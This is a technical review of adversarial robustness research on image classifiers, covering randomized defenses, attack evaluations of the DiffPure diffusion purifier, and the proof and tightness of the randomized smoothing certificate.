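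Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10. A base classifier labeled 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, and they grouped these labels into votes of different sizes. Repeated votes with fresh noise were less accurate than votes with fixed noise at every size they tested, including 100 copies, even on images that no attacker had altered. However, they counted the most common class as the answer no matter how small its lead was. The smoothing procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains when the vote is too close, which would turn many of these errors into refusals to answer.

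### Fixing the random draws

To test whether fresh randomness helps against an optimizing attacker, Lucas and colleagues built deterministic versions of three defenses by resetting the random seed before each prediction. They ran PGD against the random and deterministic versions on CIFAR-10. For randomized smoothing, the two were equally accurate under attack once the vote included about five noisy copies of the input. This suggests the robustness came from averaging rather than unpredictability.

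The second defense uses an energy-based model, a network that classifies images and also scores how likely they are to belong to the training distribution. The defense adds noise to an image and then adjusts the image to raise its score. Fixed and random noise gave nearly identical results at four limits on the perturbation.

The third was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classification. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed seed, 83% when it alternated between two seeds, and 88% when fully random. Three seeds were enough to match the random version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from denoising, since 67% is about three quarters of 88%. The other 21 percentage points must come from variation in the noise, because the denoising model was the same throughout. This variation could have protected the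 classifier or just made the attack less effective.

Later experiments found a much larger effect. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) fixed both the initial noise and the noise in the denoising steps, and used the same draws for the attack and the test. Accuracy under attack fell from 71.9% with fresh draws to 23.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet. Lucas and colleagues had described the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, so their one-seed version may have still been partly random. Lucas and colleagues also used the attack code published with each defense, and later studies found the original evaluation of DiffPure too weak.

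Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested the two sources of noise separately. They compared two purifiers that both corrupted the image with random noise, but only one of them also drew noise while denoising. When an attacker knew the noise drawn during corruption, the purifier with deterministic denoising lost almost all of its robustness, while the one with random denoising kept a large part. The latter lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew the noise from both stages.

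Liu and Wei attribute the difference between fresh and fixed draws to gradient masking, in which the randomness hides the directions an attack needs. Perturbations computed for two different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. Attacks with EOT did little better, as their perturbations had a correlation of 0.17 with those tailored to the draw used in the test.

This explains why the attacks did poorly, but an attacker who faces fresh noise has to choose a perturbation before the draw. If each draw has its own adversarial perturbation and no single perturbation works for most draws, hidden randomness protects against that attacker. The 23.7% then applies to a stronger attacker who can predict the draws. The low correlations fit this explanation, but they do not rule out a common perturbation that the attacks failed to find.

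### What a random mixture can gain

A small example shows how hidden randomness can help. Two linear classifiers label an input correctly, their boundaries are perpendicular, and the input lies 0.8 from each. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 1 can cross either boundary but not both, because crossing both takes a perturbation of √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.13. Each classifier alone fails under attack, but a model that picks one of them at random for each query is right half of the time.

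Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, call this a matching penny configuration, after a game in which each player tries to outguess the other's hidden choice. They define the matching penny gap at an input as

π = P(the chosen classifier can be fooled) − max over δ of P(δ fools the chosen classifier)

where δ is a permitted perturbation and the probabilities refer to the random choice of classifier. In the example the gap is 1 − ½ = ½. Let R be the adversarial risk, the expected error rate under the best possible attack. Then

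R(mixture) = average R of its members − average π

A mixture beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. If the members have parallel boundaries, any two that can be fooled can be fooled together, so the gap is zero and mixing does not help. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct the opposite extreme by arranging infinitely many linear classifiers around a single data point so that an attacker can fool each one but no two at once. The mixture then has a risk of 0, even though each classifier has a risk of 1.

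An earlier result seems to make a more general case for randomness. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove that for every deterministic classifier h₁ there is a mixture with a lower worst-case score. The mixture uses h₁ with probability α and otherwise uses a second classifier h₂, which is the best response to the best attack on h₁. In their illustration, an attacker can succeed on eight points against the original classifier, on seven after adversarial training, and on an expected 6.5 against an even mixture.

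The theorem assumes two classes, an attacker who does not randomize, and a penalty for attacking. In the main version, the penalty is λ, between 0 and 1, for each unit of probability mass the attacker moves, and α must be greater than both λ and 1 − λ. Because α is greater than 1 − λ, the probability of using h₂, 1 − α, is less than λ. The penalty for an attack that fools only h₂ is then larger than the gain, so the attacker leaves those inputs unchanged. As λ approaches zero, the range of suitable values of α shrinks to nothing.

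Pinot and colleagues also trained a mixture of two networks, which was 55% accurate on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 42% for one adversarially trained network. The theorem does not cover this test, because it assumes a penalty for attacking that PGD does not include. The attack was also too weak, even though it used the exact average of the two networks' gradients rather than a sampled estimate.

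In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag explain how such an attack can fail. In the example with perpendicular boundaries, the averaged gradient at the original input points diagonally between them. A step of length 1 in that direction moves the input only 0.71 toward each boundary, short of the required 0.8, so the attack misses perturbations that would have worked. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack for random mixtures. If the members are linear classifiers that all label the original input correctly, this attack provably finds an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists. In tests with five network architectures, it reduced the accuracy of mixtures trained by Pinot's method below that of a single adversarially trained network.

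### When a deterministic classifier does as well

For two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove a result in the opposite direction. Let h(x) be the probability that a randomized classifier answers 1. For any threshold α between 0 and 1, let h^α be the deterministic classifier that answers 1 when h(x) > α. Then

R(h) ≥ ∫₀¹ R(h^α) dα ≥ inf_α R(h^α)

The randomized classifier's risk is at least the average risk of the threshold classifiers, which is at least the risk of the best of them. In the perpendicular example, suppose the correct label is 1. With a threshold below ½, the deterministic model outputs 1 if either linear classifier does, and the attacker needs a perturbation of 1.13 to fool it. With a higher threshold, both must output 1, and a perturbation of 0.8 is enough. The average risk over all thresholds is ½, the same as the mixture's. The best threshold for a whole data set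 depends on the inputs of both classes.

This result applies to a model that adds noise z to its input once and outputs the label f(x + z). Its threshold version outputs 1 when P(f(x + z) = 1) > α, which is randomized smoothing when α = ½. For some α, the threshold version is therefore at least as robust as the single-draw model, but that α may not be ½.

The theorem does not show that every form of averaging works. Dbouk and Shanbhag's later paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), shows that a random mixture is never riskier than its worst member, whereas a deterministic ensemble that adds up its members' scores can be riskier than all of them. Voting over draws fixed in advance has better support. According to a theorem in *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024), such a vote has an adversarial loss close to that of the randomized classifier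 if it uses enough draws, and the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of options the attacker has. For smoothing, however, the usual certificate does not hold if the attacker knows the seed that fixes the draws.

The theorems for and against randomness differ mainly in the penalty they assign to an attack. Pinot's attacker is penalized for each attack, while in Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' model the attacker perturbs every input without penalty. Whether randomness helps also depends on which deterministic classifiers are available. The rule "answer 1 if either linear classifier does" is not itself linear, so a random mixture can help someone restricted to linear classifiers, even if it would be unnecessary with a wider choice of models.

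The threshold theorem also fails with more than two classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs data distributions on which the best randomized classifier has a significantly lower adversarial risk than the best deterministic one. It identifies three structural conditions that the data must meet for randomness to help. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have more than two classes, so the threshold theorem does not rule out a benefit from randomness on them.

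All of these risks are averages over a single random draw per attacked input. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues explicitly leave aside attackers who try repeatedly. The mixture of two perpendicular classifiers is right half of the time on one attacked query, so it has about a 0.1% chance of being right on all ten if the attacker makes ten queries.

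## Attack experiments on diffusion purification, 2022 to 2026

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reported about 71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for DiffPure, the purifier in the fixed-seed experiments above. Later evaluations at the same perturbation limit found accuracy as low as 10%. Part of the drop is due to better attacks, and much of the rest is due to stricter rules for counting a success.

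### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise in many small steps. DiffPure combines an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier and retrains neither. It first adds noise to the input x:

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε,  ε ~ N(0, I)

Time t runs from 0 (the original image) to 1 (almost pure noise), while α falls from 1 toward 0. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, Nie and colleagues stop adding noise at t* = 0.1, where α is about 0.9. On the diffusion model's pixel scale of −1 to 1, the noise at that point has a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly five times the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. The diffusion model then runs backward from t* to 0 in 100 steps, each of which removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise, and the classifier labels the result.

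If t* is too small, the perturbation survives, and if t* is too large, the noise destroys the image's content. Nie and colleagues prove that the added noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but this does not give a radius within which a particular image's label is safe. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean original. That bound equals the size of the perturbation plus two terms that are never negative, so it cannot show that purification brings an image closer to the original. In practice, according to *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025), diffusion models generally push perturbed images away from the clean ones.

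The evidence for DiffPure was therefore experimental. With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, it correctly labeled 89.02% of unperturbed images and, under AutoAttack, 70.64% of a random sample of 512 test images. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 that used no extra data reached 65.24%.

### Why the gradients are hard to compute

Standard software computes a gradient by storing the intermediate results of the whole calculation, so the memory it needs grows with the number of denoising steps. Because each step runs a deep network, the gradient passes through thousands of layers between the loss and the input, and it can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Fresh noise at every step also makes the gradient vary from run to run.

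Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second differential equation instead of storing the intermediate results. They tested it on a one-dimensional Gaussian example with a known answer, and the error shrank as the steps got smaller. The method is exact in theory, but with a real diffusion model its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

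Four other groups then attacked DiffPure with different gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used a shortened version of the purifier, called a surrogate process. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) computed the gradient of the full process within ordinary memory limits. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) changed how the attack combines gradients from different draws, and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) corrected errors in earlier gradient code.

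The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. WRN-28-10 is the smaller WideResNet classifier and WRN-70-16 is the larger. In the attack column, the numbers in parentheses are the number of steps and the number of draws averaged per step.

| Evaluation | Classifier | Attack | Gradient | Purifications per test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack (100 × 20) | Adjoint | 1 | 70.64% |
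| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | PGD (200 × 20) | Adjoint | 1 | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | PGD (200 × 20) | Surrogate | 1 | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack (100 × 20) | Surrogate | 1 | 63.60% |
| Kang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | DiffAttack | Full | 1 | 46.88% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Gradient attack (20 × 10) | Full, corrected | 20, all must be right | 30.86% |
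| Lee and Kim | WRN-70-16 | PGD (200 × 20) | Surrogate | 1 | 51.13% |
| Kang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | DiffAttack | Full | 1 | 45.31% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | PGD (150 × 10) | Surrogate | 10, averaged | 52.73% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | DiffHammer (150 × 10) | Surrogate, one path | 10, averaged | 42.54% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | DiffHammer (150 × 10) | Surrogate, one path | 10, all must be right | 22.66% |
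| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | AutoAttack (100 × 10) | Full, corrected | 10, majority vote | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | AutoAttack (100 × 10) | Full, corrected | 10, all must be right | 17.19% |

The settings are very similar but not identical. For example, Wang and colleagues ran DiffPure with 20 denoising steps instead of 100, and the test samples ranged from 256 to 512 images.

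### Errors in the gradient

Lee and Kim's first two rows differ only in how the attacker computed the gradient. Their surrogate covers the same amount of noise in 20 denoising steps instead of 100, few enough to differentiate through directly. The surrogate differs slightly from the purifier under attack, but using its gradient lowered accuracy by 27.5 percentage points more than using the adjoint method. A four-step surrogate gave a much weaker attack, which left accuracy at 62.93%.

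Lee and Kim also tested a version of the purifier that denoised deterministically in ten steps, few enough to compute an exact gradient. Accuracy was 70.47% against attacks using the adjoint method and 35.96% against attacks using the exact gradient. Both methods were meant to compute the gradient of the same process, so numerical error probably caused the difference.

Kang and colleagues kept all the denoising steps. Their program saves the image after each step, then works backward, rebuilding the calculation for one step at a time and discarding it before moving on. Memory use stays almost constant even for 1,000 steps. They also added a second term to the attacker's loss:

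L = L_class + λ · E[ w(t) · d(xₜ, xₜ′) ]

Here xₜ is the image at time t while DiffPure adds noise, xₜ′ is the image at the same time t while DiffPure removes it, d is the distance between them, w(t) is a weight, and λ balances this term against the rest of the attack objective. The term increases as the two paths move apart, and it provides a gradient at intermediate steps instead of only at the end of the chain.

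DiffAttack's extra term may have contributed little. When Kassis and colleagues ran DiffAttack with corrected gradients, it did exactly as well as plain AutoAttack against a majority vote on CIFAR-10. On one ImageNet classifier it did worse than AutoAttack, leaving accuracy 9.4 points higher. Lee and Kim's surrogate attack had also reached 47% without such a term.

Saving and rebuilding steps also introduced errors. One widely used software library rounds the time values, so the rebuilt step could run at a slightly different time from the original. Some programs did not reproduce the same random noise, which matters for purifiers whose later calculations depend on it. Others averaged too few random draws. After fixing these problems, Kassis and colleagues ran a ten-step attack and tested each image once. DiffPure's accuracy was 48.05%, close to the earlier results of Lee and Kim and of Kang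 and colleagues. A longer attack might have lowered it further, but the comparison suggests that much of the later fall to 17% comes from how the researchers counted successes.

### Lucky failures and single tests

AutoAttack stops at the first misclassification, which weakens it against DiffPure as it did against random transformations. Suppose each step of an attack produces an image that fools DiffPure on 5% of draws. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one misclassification is 99%. AutoAttack then saves the misclassified image, which DiffPure will classify correctly on 95% of new draws. Someone who retests the saved images will conclude that the defense is robust, although the attack stopped too early.

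Kang and colleagues avoided this error by continuing to alter images that the model had already misclassified. The same error probably explains much of the difference between AutoAttack (63.60%) and PGD (46.84%) in Lee and Kim's experiments, where both attacks used the same surrogate gradient. PGD also ran for twice as many steps, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT over AutoAttack for evaluating purifiers.

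Kassis and colleagues call testing with a single purification per image statistically invalid, which is too strong if the attacker has only one attempt. Averaged over 512 images, one purification each gives an unbiased estimate of how often that attacker fails, with a standard error of about two percentage points. It does not show how the chance of failure varies between images, which determines how often an attacker succeeds with repeated attempts. In Wang and colleagues' DiffPure test, 46.3% of the attacked images were classified correctly after some of ten purifications and incorrectly after others.

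Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of the chance of surviving M attempts requires at least M test draws. If the model fails on n of N draws, the estimate is

C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An image that fails once in ten draws has an estimated 50% chance of surviving five attempts. Retries are a problem for DiffPure even without an attack: it labeled unperturbed images correctly 90.98% of the time on average, but only 76.56% of them were right on all ten draws.

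The strictest figures in the table are biased in the other direction. Kassis and colleagues purified each image ten times at every step of the attack and stopped at the first success, which allows up to 1,000 draws per image. By the retry formula above, even an image that the model classifies correctly on 99% of draws would almost never survive 1,000 of them. The 17.19% is therefore not the share of finished adversarial images that would withstand ten submissions. Wang and colleagues' algorithm similarly returns the lowest result over all its iterations.

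Kassis and colleagues reply that attackers can retry as often as they like against some systems, such as spam filters. Their 30.86% figure is easier to interpret because all 20 draws came after the attack finished.

The recommended defense is a majority vote over several purified copies, which raised accuracy under attack from 17.19% to 39.45%. The stopping rule can affect the 39.45% figure too. An image that is misclassified on 30% of draws has about a 5% chance of getting six or more wrong labels out of ten, but over 100 such votes, at least one would almost certainly give the wrong label.

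### When averaging misleads the attacker

The attacks discussed so far treat the average gradient over all draws as the right direction, so that the only problem is estimating it accurately. Wang and colleagues object that the average can itself be the wrong target. Suppose that the attacker chooses a number r between −1 and 1, and that DiffPure's draws fall into two equally common groups with losses

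L_A(r) = 1 − 2(r − 1)²,  L_B(r) = 1 − 2(r + 1)²

The defense misclassifies the image on a group's draws when that group's loss is above zero. The average loss is −1 − 2r², which is highest at r = 0, where both groups' losses are −1 and the attack fails on every draw. At r = 1 the attack succeeds on every draw in group A, which is half of all draws, but the average loss is lower because group B's loss has fallen to −7. Averaging over more draws would only lead the attacker to r = 0 more reliably.

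The difficulty arises because average loss is a stand-in for the attacker's goal, a high probability of misclassification. Once a draw is classified correctly, making that classification more secure doesn't reduce the probability of misclassification, but it still lowers the average loss. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two groups of draws whose best perturbations are far enough apart. The proof assumes that each group's loss has a single smooth peak, which need not hold for a neural network.

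The DiffHammer attack looks for the largest set of random purification draws that one perturbation can fool. At each step, it estimates how likely each of ten draws is to belong to that set and gives more weight to the gradients of the likely members. To save time, it computes the classifier's gradients for all ten purified images but backpropagates their weighted sum through only one purification.

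DiffPure's average accuracy was 42.54% under DiffHammer, compared with 52.73% under PGD with ordinary averaging. Two attacks designed to reduce the variance of the gradient were also less effective than DiffHammer, with average accuracies of 50.55% and 59.12%. This fits the claim that noise in the gradient estimate is not the only obstacle, though the attacks also differed in their update rules. DiffHammer's advantage over PGD was smaller for ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5, where average accuracy was 74.49% under DiffHammer and 78.38% under PGD.

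Kassis and colleagues dispute the explanation, arguing that an accurate gradient lets a perturbation steer the denoising toward images of the wrong class, so the draws do not divide into fixed vulnerable and safe groups. When they attacked DiffPure under a majority vote using their corrected gradients, DiffHammer and plain AutoAttack differed by only three of 256 images. On GDMP, a related purifier, DiffHammer was the weaker attack, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.8% for AutoAttack.

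One result in the same experiments favors DiffHammer. When all ten draws had to be classified correctly, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for plain AutoAttack, a difference of 18 images. Kassis and colleagues treat differences in this range as random variation. But a method that targets a subset of draws might well do better when one failure is enough and lose its advantage when it must fool a majority.

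The example shows that averaging can mislead an attack even with exact gradients and unlimited draws, so a failed EOT attack is weak evidence of robustness even when the evaluator has averaged over many draws. The experiments do not establish how often this happens with real purifiers.

### Other purifiers and robust classifiers

The high accuracy reported for later designs also depended on weak gradients. GDMP purifies an image four times and uses guidance, an extra term that keeps the result similar to the input. Its accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA, which skips the purifier when computing the gradient. Lee and Kim reduced it to 24.06% with a surrogate gradient. Removing the guidance raised accuracy under the same kind of attack to 38.44%, so the term meant to preserve the image's content had weakened the defense.

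MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process, so every gradient has to pass through the guidance. Since the guidance is itself a gradient, the attacker must differentiate twice, which standard software does not do by default. The original evaluation therefore lacked meaningful gradients and reported 92.67% accuracy with WRN-28-10. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and repeated the test using AutoAttack at 8/255, with 128 draws for both the attack and the evaluation. Accuracy fell to 25.78% by majority vote, and to 2.73% when all 128 draws had to be classified correctly.

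Lee and Kim proposed a purifier that adds and removes noise eight times, starting with small amounts, and averages over ten runs. They tried six surrogate attacks and reported the lowest accuracy, 55.82% with WRN-28-10. This was nine points better than DiffPure, but an adversarially trained network of the same size reached 66.01% under PGD. Their attack only approximated the full gradient, so the purifier's 55.82% may still be too high.

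Nie and colleagues had suggested combining purification with adversarial training, and their tests showed a gain, but Lee and Kim found that the combination reduced accuracy under attack. One adversarially trained network was 69.03% accurate under attack without purification, 58.24% with purification at t* = 0.1, and 52.97% at t* = 0.2. Wang and colleagues also found that purification weakened robust classifiers in most cases. A purifier adds little to a network that already resists small perturbations, and it also changes images in ways that can cause errors.

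The computing time these attacks need limits how thoroughly anyone can test a purifier. Lee and Kim estimate that a PGD attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, on a purifier with 30 denoising steps, would take almost ten days on one A100, a data-center graphics processor. The experiments in *Keep It Real* (2025) took two days on two such processors, even though the purifier had only nine steps. After 100 PGD steps at 8/255, the purifier's estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%. That figure applies to a deliberately weakened defense, not to DiffPure at full length.

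### An attack without a norm limit

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that defeats majority voting almost completely. Ordinary attacks change neighboring pixels independently, which produces fine-grained patterns that DiffPure's noise can hide. The new attack makes smoother, low-frequency changes by passing the altered image through a chain of filters. Each filter replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors, and the attacker chooses separate weights for every pixel.

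A learned measure of visual similarity called LPIPS, which compares the responses of a neural network to two images, takes the place of the usual norm limit. The attacker minimizes

ℓ(x′) + c · max( LPIPS(x, x′) − 0.05, 0 )

where ℓ is low when the model misclassifies the altered image x′, and c sets the penalty for exceeding the similarity limit of 0.05. Kassis and colleagues took this limit from earlier work that had found such changes imperceptible, and they discard any result that exceeds it.

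Against DiffPure with a majority vote, the attack left 2.73% and 3.13% accuracy for the two CIFAR-10 classifiers and 0% for all three ImageNet classifiers. The table above omits these figures because an image within the LPIPS limit may contain changes much larger than 8/255. They show that DiffPure, which is advertised as working against unseen threats, fails against some changes that people are unlikely to notice, but not that every image has an adversarial example within the ℓ∞ limit. With an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 on ImageNet, AutoAttack left DiffPure's majority vote with 29.69% accuracy for one classifier and 32.81% for another, which are the relevant upper bounds for that threat model.

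## The mathematical proof behind randomized smoothing

The evidence that randomized smoothing is robust comes from a theorem proved by Cohen and colleagues, not from failed attacks. The theorem uses only the frequency with which the base classifier gives each label to noisy copies of one image. It gives a distance within which no perturbation can change the majority vote. The proof finds the least favorable base classifier that would produce the same frequencies.

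### The theorem

As before, f is the base classifier and z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. For an image x, let c_A be the answer of the smoothed classifier g, i.e., the class that f is most likely to give to x + z. Suppose that two numbers pA and pB satisfy

P( f(x + z) = c_A ) ≥ pA ≥ pB ≥ P( f(x + z) = c ) for every other class c

So pA is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, and pB is an upper bound on the share of any rival. The theorem accepts bounds because real systems can only estimate the shares by sampling. The conclusion is that g(x + δ) = c_A for every perturbation δ with an ℓ2 norm below

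R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. A rival can never have more than the votes that c_A leaves over, so one can always set pB to 1 − pA. The normal distribution is symmetric, which means that Φ⁻¹(1 − pA) = −Φ⁻¹(pA), and the formula becomes

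R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. Gaussian noise can move an image to any point in the input space, so f returns c_A with probability 1 only if it returns c_A almost everywhere.

### The proof for two classes

The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud centered on x. Adding a perturbation δ with ℓ2 norm d to x shifts this cloud by δ without changing its shape. The smoothed classifier still returns c_A if f assigns c_A to more than half of the shifted cloud. We know only that f assigns c_A to at least a share pA of the original cloud, but because the two clouds overlap, this puts a lower bound on the share of the shifted cloud that f assigns to c_A.

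Now imagine an opponent who may design f freely. The opponent has to give the label c_A to a region that holds a share pA of the first cloud, and wants that region to hold as little of the second cloud as possible. For any point u, the density of the second cloud relative to the first is

μ₂(u) / μ₁(u) = exp( δ·(u − x)/σ² − d²/(2σ²) )

The product δ·(u − x) measures how far u lies from x in the direction of δ. The ratio is therefore small on the side of x away from the attack and rises steadily in the direction of δ. It gives the amount of the second cloud that the opponent must include for each unit of the first. The opponent should therefore start with the points where the ratio is lowest and continue until the region holds a share pA of the first cloud. The resulting region is a half-space, i.e., everything on one side of a flat boundary, with the boundary at right angles to δ.

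To check that no other region does better, let S be this half-space and t the density ratio at its boundary. Let A be any region with at least as much of the first cloud. Write P₁ and P₂ for probabilities under the two clouds, and A∖S for the part of A outside S. Every point in A∖S has a ratio above t, and every point in S∖A has a ratio of at most t. It follows that

P₂(A) − P₂(S) = P₂(A∖S) − P₂(S∖A) ≥ t · ( P₁(A∖S) − P₁(S∖A) ) ≥ 0

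The last step holds because A contains at least as much of the first cloud as S does. Any other region that meets this condition also gives c_A at least as large a share of the second cloud as S does. The argument also works for a base classifier whose answers are random, if the fixed region is replaced by the probability of answering c_A at each point.

This is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 for statistical testing. A statistician sees one sample and has to decide which of two distributions it came from, while keeping the rate of false alarms within a fixed limit. The most powerful rule compares the ratio of the two densities with a threshold. The opponent faces the same problem, with the two clouds as the distributions.

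What remains is to compute how much of the second cloud the half-space holds. Only the position along the direction of δ matters. Measured from x, the first cloud has mean 0 and standard deviation σ in that direction, so a half-space with a share pA of it must end at σΦ⁻¹(pA). The second cloud has mean d. The boundary is therefore Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ standard deviations above that mean, and the share of the second cloud inside the half-space is

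Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ )

The real f gives c_A at least this share, which is above one half exactly when d < R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), the radius in the theorem. The argument does not depend on the direction of δ, so the result holds for every perturbation shorter than R. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which restates the proof, notes that the certificate depends only on the class probability, so smoothing applies to any classifier without modification.

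### A worked example

Suppose that σ = 0.25 and that f labels 99% of the noisy copies of an image correctly. Then R = 0.25 × 2.326, or about 0.58. The bound from the proof gives the smallest share of the vote that the correct class can have at each distance:

| ℓ2 norm of the perturbation | Smallest possible share for the correct class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% |
| 0.10 | 97.3% |
| 0.25 | 90.8% |
| 0.40 | 76.6% |
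| 0.50 | 62.8% |
| 0.58 | 50.3% |
| 0.60 | 47.1% |

At a distance of 0.5, the correct class still has about 63% of the vote in the worst case. At 0.6, the bound falls below half and the certificate no longer applies. An adversarial example may not exist at that distance, but the 99% figure is not enough to rule one out.

The noise is much larger than any perturbation the certificate covers. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, noise at σ = 0.25 typically has a norm of about 13.9, or 24 times the certified radius of 0.58. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial one. The proof shows more precisely that only the noise along the direction of the perturbation matters. In that direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25, so a perturbation of 0.58 shifts the distribution of noisy images by 2.3 standard deviations.

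Raising σ can shrink the radius, even though σ multiplies the whole formula, because noisier images are harder to classify. Doubling σ to 0.5 in the example would increase the radius only if f still labeled more than about 88% of the noisy copies correctly.

The number of pixels does not appear in the formula for the certified radius. In a larger image, a perturbation of a given norm is spread over more pixels, so a fixed radius allows less change per pixel. Cohen and colleagues show that the radius can grow with the image. A smoothed classifier for small images can be applied to images with twice the width and height by first averaging each block of four pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the large images can carry twice the noise with no effect on the predictions, and the certified radius doubles. A change of the same size to every pixel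 also has twice the norm in the larger image, so the guarantee in terms of change per pixel stays the same.

### More than two classes

With several classes, c_A can win with less than half of the vote, and the proof needs a limit on how much a rival can gain. The same reasoning supplies one. A rival with at most a share pB of the first cloud gains the most if its region is a half-space at the opposite end, in the direction of the attack. Its share of the second cloud is then Φ( Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ ). The winner stays ahead as long as

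Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ

Solving for d gives the general formula for R. The factor of one half appears because the attack can take votes from the winner and add votes to the rival at the same time.

Using both probabilities can give a much larger certified radius. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.6 and pB = 0.2, the general formula certifies a radius of 0.14 and the simplified one only 0.06. If pA = 0.4 and pB = 0.1, the general formula still certifies 0.13, while the simplified one certifies no radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) recommends the general formula especially for high noise levels, where the votes are more widely scattered. Cohen and colleagues used the simplified formula in their experiments. It needs only one estimated probability, and it nearly agrees with the general formula when the losing votes go to a single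 rival, which they had observed was usually the case.

### A second proof

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) give a shorter proof of the same radius in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Let p(x) be the probability that f gives a particular class to a noisy copy of x. They prove that, for any f, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. A perturbation of norm d can therefore lower the top class's value and raise the runner-up's by at most d/σ each. The values start Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) apart, so they cannot meet before d reaches R.

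This version shows that the robustness comes from averaging. The base classifier's output may jump from one class to another between nearly identical images, but the vote shares are averages over a wide cloud and can only change gradually. Converting the vote shares with Φ⁻¹ makes the guarantee larger. Salman and colleagues also derive a simpler limit on how fast p(x) itself can change, but it can never certify a radius above about 0.63σ, even for a unanimous vote. In the example above, it gives 0.15 instead of 0.58.

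### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues prove that their radius R is tight, meaning that no larger radius follows from pA and pB alone. For any perturbation longer than R, the half-spaces from the proof give a base classifier that has exactly these class probabilities at x and whose smoothed version changes its answer. The two probabilities do not rule out that f is this classifier, so they are not enough to certify the perturbation. Since this is true in every direction, the set of perturbations that Gaussian smoothing can certify from pA and pB is exactly an ℓ2 ball.

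Other noise distributions give guarantees for other norms. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) use Laplace noise to derive a guarantee for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. They note that this bound is tight when there are only two classes.

For some classifiers, the radius R is also exact. If f is linear with two classes, smoothing doesn't change its predictions, and R equals the distance from x to the decision boundary at any noise level, because more noise lowers pA by just enough to cancel the larger σ. A perturbation barely longer than R can then change the prediction.

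For other classifiers, the certified radius is far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example with σ = 1. In one instance, f answers "−1" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "1" everywhere else. At x = 0, where the interval has its greatest effect, f answers "−1" for 46% of noisy copies. The vote is therefore "1" at every point on the line, so no perturbation can change it. But the theorem uses only the winning share at x = 0, which is 54%, and certifies a radius of 0.1. Adjusting the interval can bring the certified radius as close to zero as one likes while the true radius remains infinite.

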